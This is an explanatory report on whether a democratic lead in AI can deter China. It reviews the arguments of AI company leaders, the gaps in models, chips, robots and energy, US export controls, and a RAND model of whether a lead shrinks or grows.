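# Can a democratic lead in AI deter authoritarian rivals? The arguments, the evidence and two ten-year futures

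## What does it mean for democracies to lead in AI and deter rivals?

Many AI companies, officials and strategists hold that democracies must stay ahead in artificial intelligence to deter authoritarian governments, above all China's, from aggression. They argue that AI is becoming a main source of military and economic strength, and that a government facing a far stronger opponent will usually hesitate to attack it or its friends. They conclude that if democracies keep the strongest AI, some wars and lesser attacks will never happen. The best-known advocates are Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Both American companies compete with Chinese developers and would gain from many of the policies they recommend, which is a good reason to check the argument closely but doesn't make it wrong.

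### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026 that can find software flaws and chain them together without human help. Compute means the advanced chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the processing power those chips supply. It includes both the several thousand Nvidia processors that might spend months training a single model and the chips that later run the model to answer customers' questions.

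Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across a wide variety of tasks. For example, a single system would qualify if it could keep a firm's accounts, plan a chemistry experiment and write software about as well as the people who do those jobs. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei calls the term imprecise and prefers "powerful AI", which he describes as a country of geniuses in a datacenter.

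Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making action look worse than restraint. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed. If Taiwan could sink most of an invasion fleet with AI-guided drones, for example, Beijing might never send one. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, as when a government warns that it will respond to an attack on its power grid by crippling the attacker's ports.

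Coercion is the use of threats or dependence to make another state or population do what it would not otherwise choose. A country that rents all its AI from one foreign supplier may have to back that supplier's government in a trade dispute or lose the service. Strategists call it compellence when the threat aims to change something a state is already doing. Deterrence and coercion can rest on the same advantage. Drones that deter an invasion of Taiwan by guarding its beaches could also be sent to another country's coast to force its government to meet a list of demands.

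### How the claim developed

Altman argued in *Who will control the future of AI?*, a July 2024 Washington Post article, that either the United States and its allies will build AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments or movements will use it to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will rule the world, and China's stated aim of leading by 2030. He expected that authoritarian governments, if they got ahead, would force companies to hand over user data, spy on their own citizens in new ways and build new cyberweapons.

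Altman proposed four steps. American companies would protect their data centres and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Government and industry would together build many more data centres and power plants. Washington would settle its rules on chip exports and foreign investment, so that friendly countries knew what they could host. And governments would create new ways of setting norms, perhaps through something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, while continuing to talk to China.

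Altman does not claim in the article that an American lead would stop an attack. He writes about who shapes the technology and who benefits from it. His two-way choice is also too simple because it omits a world where both sides have comparable systems, and one where an elected government turns AI on its own citizens. The argument has a commercial side as well. GZERO Media, in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, detected an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself, and OpenAI is among the firms that would use the data centres Altman wants the government to help build. Altman has kept the framing, which Stan (2026) traces in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* from the 2024 article through his appearances before Congress.

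Amodei's essay added the military side of the claim three months later. Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy by itself, and he notes that it could improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats want. He therefore argues that democracies have to tilt the outcome themselves. His "current guess" at how to do so is what he calls the entente strategy, a name he credits to a then-forthcoming paper from RAND, the American policy research institute.

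In this strategy, a coalition of democracies first secures the supply chain for AI, expands its own capacity quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. This gives it a clear, though perhaps temporary, advantage, which it turns into military superiority, the "stick" in Amodei's terms. The coalition also offers a carrot, a share in the benefits of powerful AI, to any country that supports its effort to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries grow isolated, until they too are better off giving up the competition with democracies in order to receive the benefits and avoid fighting a superior foe. If all goes well, the advantage becomes durable, and the world arrives at an "eternal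 1991", a permanent version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Much of this goes beyond deterrence. Pressing a government to abandon a contest it is already in, rather than to hold back from attacking its neighbours, is closer to compellence, with a reward attached. Amodei also hopes that democracies will use superior AI to provide channels of information that autocracies lack the technical ability to block. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary on the essay, identifies the reward for autocracies and the plan to defeat censorship as the parts that had not appeared in print before. The physicist Max Tegmark rejected the whole approach in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He called it fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethics or geopolitics, and reported that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

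In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Amodei gave a different reason for wanting a lead. If the United States and China are level, he argued, neither can risk slowing down to make its systems safe. If the United States is two years ahead, it can perhaps spend six months of that lead on safety and still be ahead. This is a sensible use of a lead, but it leaves less of the lead for deterrence. Amodei also thought China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but he called that almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to come in 2026, 2027 or at the latest 2030.

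The plainest statement about deterrence came in May 2026, in Anthropic's *2028* paper: "The United States' overwhelming AI advantage is a powerful deterrent to aggression." Despite the present tense, the sentence describes an imagined 2028 in which American models are one to two years ahead. Anthropic does not say what kind of aggression it means or how the deterrence would work. The preceding sentence is about AI helping democracies close the gaps in their cyber defences that Chinese hackers exploit, which would be deterrence by denial. Anthropic also expects the lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, which is a different use of the same advantage.

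In June 2026 Amodei updated the entente proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members of the coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another with AI-led cyberdefences, AI-powered drones and shared intelligence, and they would have to renounce AI-powered repression at home. Countries that are less naturally aligned could join later if they met the standards. The emphasis on mutual defence makes this version easier to read as deterrence than the 2024 one, although its stated aims still include containing and outcompeting the regimes that stay outside.

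In September, Amodei also argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities without giving up the American lead, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In November he repeated, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, criticized the September essay, as Sputnik reported in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). Both outlets belong to governments with a stake in the matter, but the criticism at least shows how official China chose to respond in public.

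### Who leads, in what, by how much, and against which act

In Anthropic's hopeful version of 2028, every company at the frontier is American, and a few allies act as suppliers. The paper names TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea, which make chips, and ASML of the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. It also lists Japan, but most of the world's democracies are missing. Sebastian Mallaby, speaking in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, pointed out that even the United States depends on Dutch lithography machines and East Asian chip factories, and suggested thinking about which choke points each side holds. Anthropic mentions Taiwan only as a home of chip technology, but the island is also the most likely target of the war that people most want to deter. Part of the chip supply behind the democratic lead is therefore within reach of the state that the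 lead is supposed to restrain.

The debate about authoritarian rivals is mostly about China. Altman also named Russia, but Anthropic focuses on the Chinese Communist Party because China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled laboratories trying to build frontier AI, and because the party runs the world's largest authoritarian state.

Anthropic divides the AI competition into four fronts: the capability of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and a country's political stability while its economy changes. It ranks capability first, but concedes that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by putting them to work faster in its economy and security services. This matters for deterrence because a general planning a campaign cares about what the other side has in the field. In *The Race to What?*, a critique of Amodei that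 accepts the need for enough strength to deter, Bauschard (2026) goes further and asks why models should count as decisive while manufacturing, energy, engineering talent, alliances and logistics get less attention.

The size of the lead varies from text to text. In May 2026 Anthropic put American models at least several months ahead and thought a lead of 12 to 24 months was achievable. In his most dramatic comparison, in the June essay, Amodei wrote that a country three years behind might resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. None of these texts explains why deterrence should begin at one year, two or three. Time is also an imprecise measure of a lead, since a year's lead is a much wider gap in ability when AI is improving quickly than when it is improving slowly.

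The acts that a lead is meant to deter differ at least as much. An invasion of Taiwan would be a single enormous decision, made by a few leaders after preparations that satellites can see, and failure would be a disaster for them. Cyberattacks are cheap, constant and easy to deny. Pressure on neighbours, such as coast guard ships in disputed waters or a sudden ban on imports, usually stays below the level at which anyone would fight. A lead could therefore discourage an invasion but do little about cyberattacks or pressure on neighbours. Anthropic's own account is consistent with this, since it says that America is ahead in AI and that the Chinese state is already hacking governments and companies around the world. Supporters of that account can answer that the present lead is too small, but they then need to estimate how large it would have to be.

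### The five premises

For an AI lead to deter a particular act, five things have to be true together:

1. The lead exists, in something that bears on the act.
2. It lasts until the rival makes its decision.
3. It converts into usable power, such as weapons, defences or intelligence that forces can bring to bear.
4. The rival sees it and judges it roughly correctly.
5. The rival responds with restraint, and does not race harder, strike early or attack in some other way.

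A chain of five premises like this one can be weak even when each premise looks sound. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. Peace could still last if the chain fails, because nuclear weapons, trade and the difficulty of landing an army on Taiwan may restrain Beijing whatever happens in AI. So a decade without an invasion would not prove that the AI lead had prevented one.

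The advocates have concentrated on the first items on the list. Anthropic's paper is mostly about whether the lead exists and how to keep it. It covers the gap in compute, smuggled chips, and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The paper has one good piece of evidence that a lead can be converted into power. Access to Mythos Preview let the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in a month than in the whole of 2025, which is a real and quick gain for defenders. Anthropic also expects new abilities in targeting or in coordinating drone swarms to reach the field within weeks. This is plausible for software, but the drones themselves still have to be manufactured.

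There is a little evidence that China is watching. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted to Mythos Preview by comparing China to someone sharpening swords while the other side sets up a Gatling gun. But a country that feels outgunned may back down or may rush to catch up, and we can't tell from the quotation which China would do. The published case is weakest on this point. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage, and also why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to provide one. The entente strategy makes the first question harder to answer. Deterrence works when holding back leaves the rival better off than attacking, but under Amodei's plan, a Chinese government that held back would still face a coalition that meant to isolate it and get uncensored AI to its citizens.

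## Who leads now in AI models, chips and factories?

The first of the five premises is that a lead exists, and whether it holds depends on the layer of the technology. In December 2026 American companies have the strongest models, but they are only months ahead. The United States and its allies have several times as much compute as China. China is ahead in most of the physical goods that would put AI to use in factories and on battlefields, such as robots, drones, batteries and magnets.

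### Models

To measure in months how far Chinese models trail American ones, evaluators usually find when an American model first reached a Chinese model's test score and count the time between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

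Government testers get similar results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own technical paper gave a lag of three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. A developer can choose which benchmarks it reports, and even an honest choice tends to favour what its engineers worked on.

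Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as closed models four to seven months older, as Clark reported in *Import AI 465* (2026). Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag is a rough guide to how far China is behind, but it leaves out any model whose weights a Chinese company has not released. Epoch AI (2026) compares open and closed models on general ability and finds an average lag of four months since January.

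The sharpest disagreement came in July, when Moonshot AI of Beijing released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed to Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers, where K3 had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 40 per cent lower cost. But Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship with Fable 5. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

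A week after the release, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test of K3's hacking skills. One part gave each model 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measured how far it could turn them into working attacks. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the second part, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest models.

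These were preliminary results on a small set of tests, and nobody was defending the simulated network. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, which is appropriate for comparing what each state could do with its own technology but overstates what the versions ordinary customers use can do. Even so, a model that people like as much as an American one in conversation was well behind at breaking into computers, an ability that matters far more to a military planner.

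Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, narrowed the gap in general ability again in October. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gives it 55 points on an index of ten evaluations, including office work, coding and science. At the time, Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, and the other American flagships, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, all had 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi at only 46 or 47 on the same index, 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. Kimi's own score should not have fallen, so the index may have been rescaled, and EconoTimes is a minor outlet. Still, the wider gap is consistent with Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), which in late November described a lag of up to nine months.

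Swings like this partly reflect release dates. The measured gap widens when an American company releases a new model and narrows when a Chinese company releases a competing one, so an average over several years is more informative than a single reading. Even a small gap in scores can take many months to close on a test where most good models already get close to full marks. The performance gap between the top American and Chinese models was only 2.7 per cent in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026).

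Outsiders can't compare the models that companies keep private, so the gap between what each government could use in a crisis may be larger or smaller than the public ranking suggests. CAISI compares publicly released models, but Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, and it reports that Chinese laboratories are also starting to keep their best models private. On the public evidence, Chinese models are about four to nine months behind in general ability, and the joint cyber test suggests a larger gap in the hardest kinds of hacking.

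### How distillation narrows the gap

Distillation helps explain how developers with far fewer chips stay this close. A developer sends another company's model a very large number of questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to reproduce them. The other company has already done the long trial and error, so the developer needs much less compute to reach a similar level on the same kinds of task. Distillation can bring a developer close to the level of the model it copies, but doesn't by itself take the developer past it.

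American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes this as part of a wider effort to get round China's shortage of computing power, which also includes smuggling chips and renting foreign hardware. The Brookings Institution, cited in the law and policy journal Just Security, is more cautious, saying that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories approach American performance with far less computing power.

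Moonshot is the company most directly accused. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said it had distilled Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the model's weak cyber results support the charge. The inference is reasonable, since a company that blocks requests for hacking help also makes that skill harder to copy. But a model could show the same weakness because its makers had fewer chips or cared less about hacking.

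Moonshot has answered that K3's gains came from its own new designs. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, by the Chinese columnist She Zongming (2026), offers better evidence than this denial. American companies strengthened their defences against distillation during the summer, and for about two months Chinese developers released only light, cheap models, which many readers took as an admission of copying. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro, a clear improvement, with the defences in place. This makes it hard to believe that Chinese progress is all copying, but it doesn't show how much the earlier models depended on distillation.

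The word "attack" is also disputed. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique and treats the American campaign as politics. Developers everywhere distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the American complaint is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

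### How a chip gets made, and where

Nvidia and AMD, both American, design advanced AI chips for sale, while Google and Amazon design them for their own data centres. Huawei is the leading Chinese designer. China has plenty of skilled chip engineers but is weaker in the steps after design.

A factory then has to print the design onto silicon. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The light's short wavelength lets these machines print the finest features in one exposure. China cannot buy them. Its factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to tighten restrictions on DUV machines and their maintenance.

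TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the American designers' chips. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside it to supply data as fast as it can use it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory, and China can't yet make it at scale. A Chinese company could therefore have a competitive design and still be unable to produce enough finished chips.

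The United States therefore shares its lead in chips with its allies. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a comparison of the two sides by the economic research firm Rhodium Group, stresses that American dominance depends on foreign manufacturers and on suppliers that have no substitute. Taiwan is the most exposed of these allies. The island is only about 130 kilometres from the Chinese mainland at its nearest point, and although TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, replacing its Taiwanese factories would take years.

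### How large the compute gap is

Estimates of US AI compute range from about five to 50 times China's, mainly because they count different things. The lowest comes from the US Federal Reserve, which counted capacity already in place. It found in October 2025 that the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 per cent, Just Security reports.

Anthropic's much larger figure compares the annual output of two companies, not two countries. It cites an analysis of their product plans in which Huawei makes 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, which are ratios of 25 to one and 50 to one. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own or rent, which makes the gap between the countries look too wide, but it also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon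 design, which makes the gap look too narrow. Actual output may also differ from the companies' plans.

Anthropic also cites a study estimating that the United States would have roughly 11 times the compute of China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions, as Anthropic is asking it to do. But even by the estimate of the Federal Reserve, which does not sell AI, China is far behind.

Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu, three of China's main AI developers, have said much the same. In January 2026 they warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up and blamed the chip controls, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). But one analyst told Semafor that they might be lobbying Beijing to let them buy powerful Nvidia chips.

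### How the controls work, and how companies get round them

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Washington can control a processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a distributor sells in Singapore.

The policy has changed direction more than once. After a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip, to China, and in January 2026 the department began reviewing applications one by one. China then required its own import licences, and the first H200s arrived under them in August, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). The American licences were thought to cover up to 100,000 chips per buyer, but most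 of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

As of December 2026, Nvidia can legally sell the H200 to China with a licence, but it isn't shipping it. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics" were changing its market.

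A Chinese company that can't import a chip can buy one through a middleman who hides the destination, or rent one in another country and use it over the internet. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and American investigators suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A headline in The Information links Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed, to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. The Justice Department's criminal investigation is still open, so the diversion remains an allegation.

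Renting chips abroad, by contrast, was largely legal until November. It also distorts counts of chips by location, because chips in Malaysia that train Chinese models are counted as Malaysia's.

On 19 November 2026 a new American rule came into force to close this gap. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). Anyone who exports advanced chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

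The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. An H200 rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. Linked data centres count together, so a firm can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between them. Companies also need licences to sell these chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned operations.

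The rule is strict as written, but it depends on what the seller knows, and a dishonest customer will try to hide the facts. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. Diplomacy may also weaken enforcement. ABC News reported that Trump, who was about to meet Xi for the third time that year, suggested the commerce secretary had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Members of Congress want further measures, including a system to track chips after sale and pressure on the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment.

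The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration that the Trump administration had never enforced. Morrison Foerster notes that the repeal removed the export classification for model weights.

### Robots, minerals and electricity

China leads in industrial robots. It had about 2.03 million in use in 2024, against 394,000 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. That lead of about five to one is roughly as large as the US lead in compute by the Federal Reserve's figure. China also has many more factory workers, so its lead per worker is smaller. Japan, South Korea and Germany each have several hundred thousand robots, so an alliance that included them would compare much better with China than the United States does alone.

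The materials are harder to replace. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, according to the International Energy Agency, and makes a similar share of the strongest permanent magnets, which are used in the motors of drones, robots and electric cars. It also makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries, and the Chinese company DJI dominates the market for small drones. Rhodium Group concludes that China could disrupt American manufacturing of robots and autonomous vehicles by restricting these supplies.

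China also has an advantage in electricity. It generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice the American total, and Rhodium Group calls power supply and transmission the core constraint on new AI data centres outside China. China can therefore power enormous data centres, but it has too few good chips to fill them. American companies are waiting for power to run the chips they have.

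Rhodium Group divides the technology into eight layers, from raw materials to applications, and compares China with the United States and a group of allies. It judges that China is the only country with a credible path to high self-sufficiency across all eight. The allies could match it only by pooling their demand and factories, which would require them to agree on trade policy as well as AI.

### What each side is trying to win

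The United States and China are pursuing partly different goals in AI. American laboratories have invested in frontier models that need huge amounts of compute, because they believe better hardware will produce transformative abilities. China has focused on open models and rapid deployment across its economy, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress. Funding explains some of the difference. Private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in the Stanford index, while Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors, plans to spend $53 billion over three years, as Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports.

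The Chinese government's main programme, AI+, aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70 per cent of the economy by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Rhodium Group calls these targets vague and hard to quantify. A company that tries a chatbot once and a factory that runs on AI day and night might both count towards them. The targets show that China wants rapid adoption, but they don't measure how much businesses use AI, so they can't show that China is ahead. American companies are also adopting cheap open-weight models for routine work, so the two countries' strategies overlap.

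It is less clear whether China is also racing for AGI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and describes China's approach as a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding goal for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be. Individual companies differ. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July that AGI was still the company's mission, according to Rhodium Group, and DeepSeek has the same goal.

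American intelligence agencies describe a broader ambition in their 2025 threat assessment, which Just Security quotes. They judge that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. The two views are compatible, because a country could become the most influential by supplying the models, robots and networks that everyone else uses, without building the most intelligent system. If that is Beijing's aim, a six-month American lead in models threatens it less than Washington tends to assume.

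### Large leads, thin leads and Chinese leads

| Layer | Measure | United States and allies | China | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Average gap on a general index | Ahead | 7 months behind (range 4 to 14) | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Models | Government test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ahead | About 8 months behind | April 2026 | CAISI |
| Models | Average progress in a 32-step simulated attack | Step 28.5 | Step 17 | July 2026 | UK AISI / CAISI |
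| Models | Artificial Analysis index, best model | 58 | 55 | October 2026 | Willison |
| Models | Gap on the same index | Ahead | 11 to 12 points behind | December 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Chips | Share of high-end AI compute | 74% (US only) | 14% | October 2025 | Just Security |
| Chips | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | 100% | 4%, then 2% | 2026 and 2027, projected | Anthropic |
| Chips | Relative compute under tighter controls | About 11 (US only) | 1 | Projection cited May 2026 | Anthropic |
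| Factories | Industrial robots in use | 394,000 (US only) | 2.03 million | 2024 | International Federation of Robotics |
| Materials | Share of rare-earth refining | About a tenth, with the rest of the world | About nine-tenths | 2024 | International Energy Agency |
| Energy | Electricity generated | About 4,400 TWh (US only) | About 10,000 TWh | 2024 | National statistics |

The alliance has a large lead in chips. It would remain large even if the most generous estimates were wrong by half, and China can't remove it by copying software. But the lead is geographically vulnerable because so much of it depends on Taiwan. The alliance's lead in models is so small that one good Chinese release could halve it on a popular index, although it looks more solid in hacking. China leads in robots, batteries, magnets and electricity, and the alliance would need years of construction to close some of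 those gaps.

The American lead in models and chips is most directly relevant to deterring cyberattacks, which rely almost entirely on software. A war over Taiwan would also use up thousands of drones, missiles and ships, so the side with the better models would still need factories, magnets and batteries to make use of those models.

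## Would an early lead shrink or grow over ten years?

A lead can deter an attack only if it still exists when a rival decides whether to attack, which could be years from now. The evidence so far suggests that a lead in models will stay small unless AI takes over most of AI research and the leader keeps the results to itself. A lead in chips should last longer, but it could fade within ten years without constant investment.

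### Two views of a head start

Many analysts expect rivals to catch up, because they can hire good researchers, copy what works and spend more. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre of RAND call the American lead fragile. They argue that being first may not be decisive once frontier models become easier to get, and that success will then depend on who uses the technology best.

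Others expect a lead to reinforce itself. Anthropic argues that a company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and that this cycle will speed up as models do more of the research on their own successors. Better models also bring in more money for chips, though Anthropic argues for these effects rather than measuring them.

The two views imply very different leads after ten years. As a toy example, suppose a 12-month lead shrinks continuously at 20 per cent a year. After ten years it is 12 × e^(−0.2 × 10), or about 1.6 months. If it grows at the same rate, it is 12 × e^(0.2 × 10), or about 89 months (more than seven years). But after the first year the two leads would be 9.8 and 14.7 months. The measured gap between American and Chinese models has varied between four and 14 months since 2023, so it would be hard to tell early on whether the lead was shrinking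 or growing.

### How the RAND model works

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) tries to find the boundary between a lead that shrinks and one that grows. A decisive advantage is a lead that rivals can no longer close or contest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar phrase for an advantage big enough to allow "complete world domination". Sytsma's version is economic and less extreme. The leader's advantage reinforces itself, so that without a large outside shock, the follower can't restore the balance in time by changing its policies.

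The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

- **Technology (x):** how good each side's AI is.
- **Deployment (z):** how much of the economy's work the AI does.
- **Hardware (h):** the chips, data centres and power available to run it.
- **Capital (k):** all other machines, buildings and equipment.

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. Zero means that the two sides are level, and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Together the gaps produce a gap in income per person, y. With simpler letters for some of Sytsma's symbols, the main equations are:

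- y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)
- yearly change in x = a·x + β·(z or h, whichever is smaller)
- yearly change in z = b·z + ρ·x − τ·(z − h), where the last term applies only if z is larger than h
- yearly change in h = c·h + μ·y

The letters a, b and c describe how each gap changes by itself. A negative value means the gap shrinks as the follower catches up, and a positive value means it grows. The toy example above is the technology equation with only the a term, with a set first at −0.2 and then at 0.2.

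The other letters represent the links between the gaps. β is learning by doing, or how much developers improve their AI by watching it at work. ρ is the effect of better AI on how widely people use it. μ is the share of extra income that goes into more hardware, and τ is how much a hardware shortage limits deployment. The leader also starts with a bonus in technology, deployment and hardware, which later fades.

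Sytsma studies four cases, which combine plentiful or scarce hardware with fast or slow investment. When hardware is plentiful and investment is fast, technology and deployment reinforce each other directly, and the income gap follows immediately. Slow investment delays the income gap but doesn't change whether it eventually closes. When hardware is scarce, the leader can deploy only as much AI as its chips allow. This slows the leader but can also protect its lead, because the richer side can afford more chips. If investment is also slow, all these effects are delayed.

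With plentiful hardware, the gap closes if catching up is stronger than the loop in which better AI leads to wider use and wider use leads to better AI. The condition is that a + b is negative and a × b is larger than β × ρ. In one of Sytsma's examples, a and b are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. Then a × b is 0.0625 and β × ρ is only 0.005, so the two sides converge. In another, a and b are both −0.2, while β and ρ are both 0.9. Then a × b is 0.04 and β × ρ is 0.81, so the gap widens even though the follower is copying the leader's technology quickly.

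When hardware is scarce and investment is fast, whether an early lead shrinks or grows depends mainly on whether a × (c + μ) is larger than β × μ. The feedback loop now runs through money, because income buys chips, chips allow more deployment, and deployment improves the technology, which raises income again.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these letters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Each value in a range was equally likely. Each run covered 20 years, with a head start of three, six, 12 or 24 months and either fast or slow investment.

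| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but stays under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
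| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

Sytsma counts both of the last two columns as decisive economic advantage, and together they make up about 79 per cent of all runs. But the middle group hardly looks like dominance, since the leader in those runs was on average only 30 per cent richer than the follower after 20 years. The last group is clearly dominance. To become 100 times richer than the follower in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

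A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but had almost no effect on how often the gap closed. If the model is right, the length of today's lead matters less than whether AI progress speeds up further AI progress.

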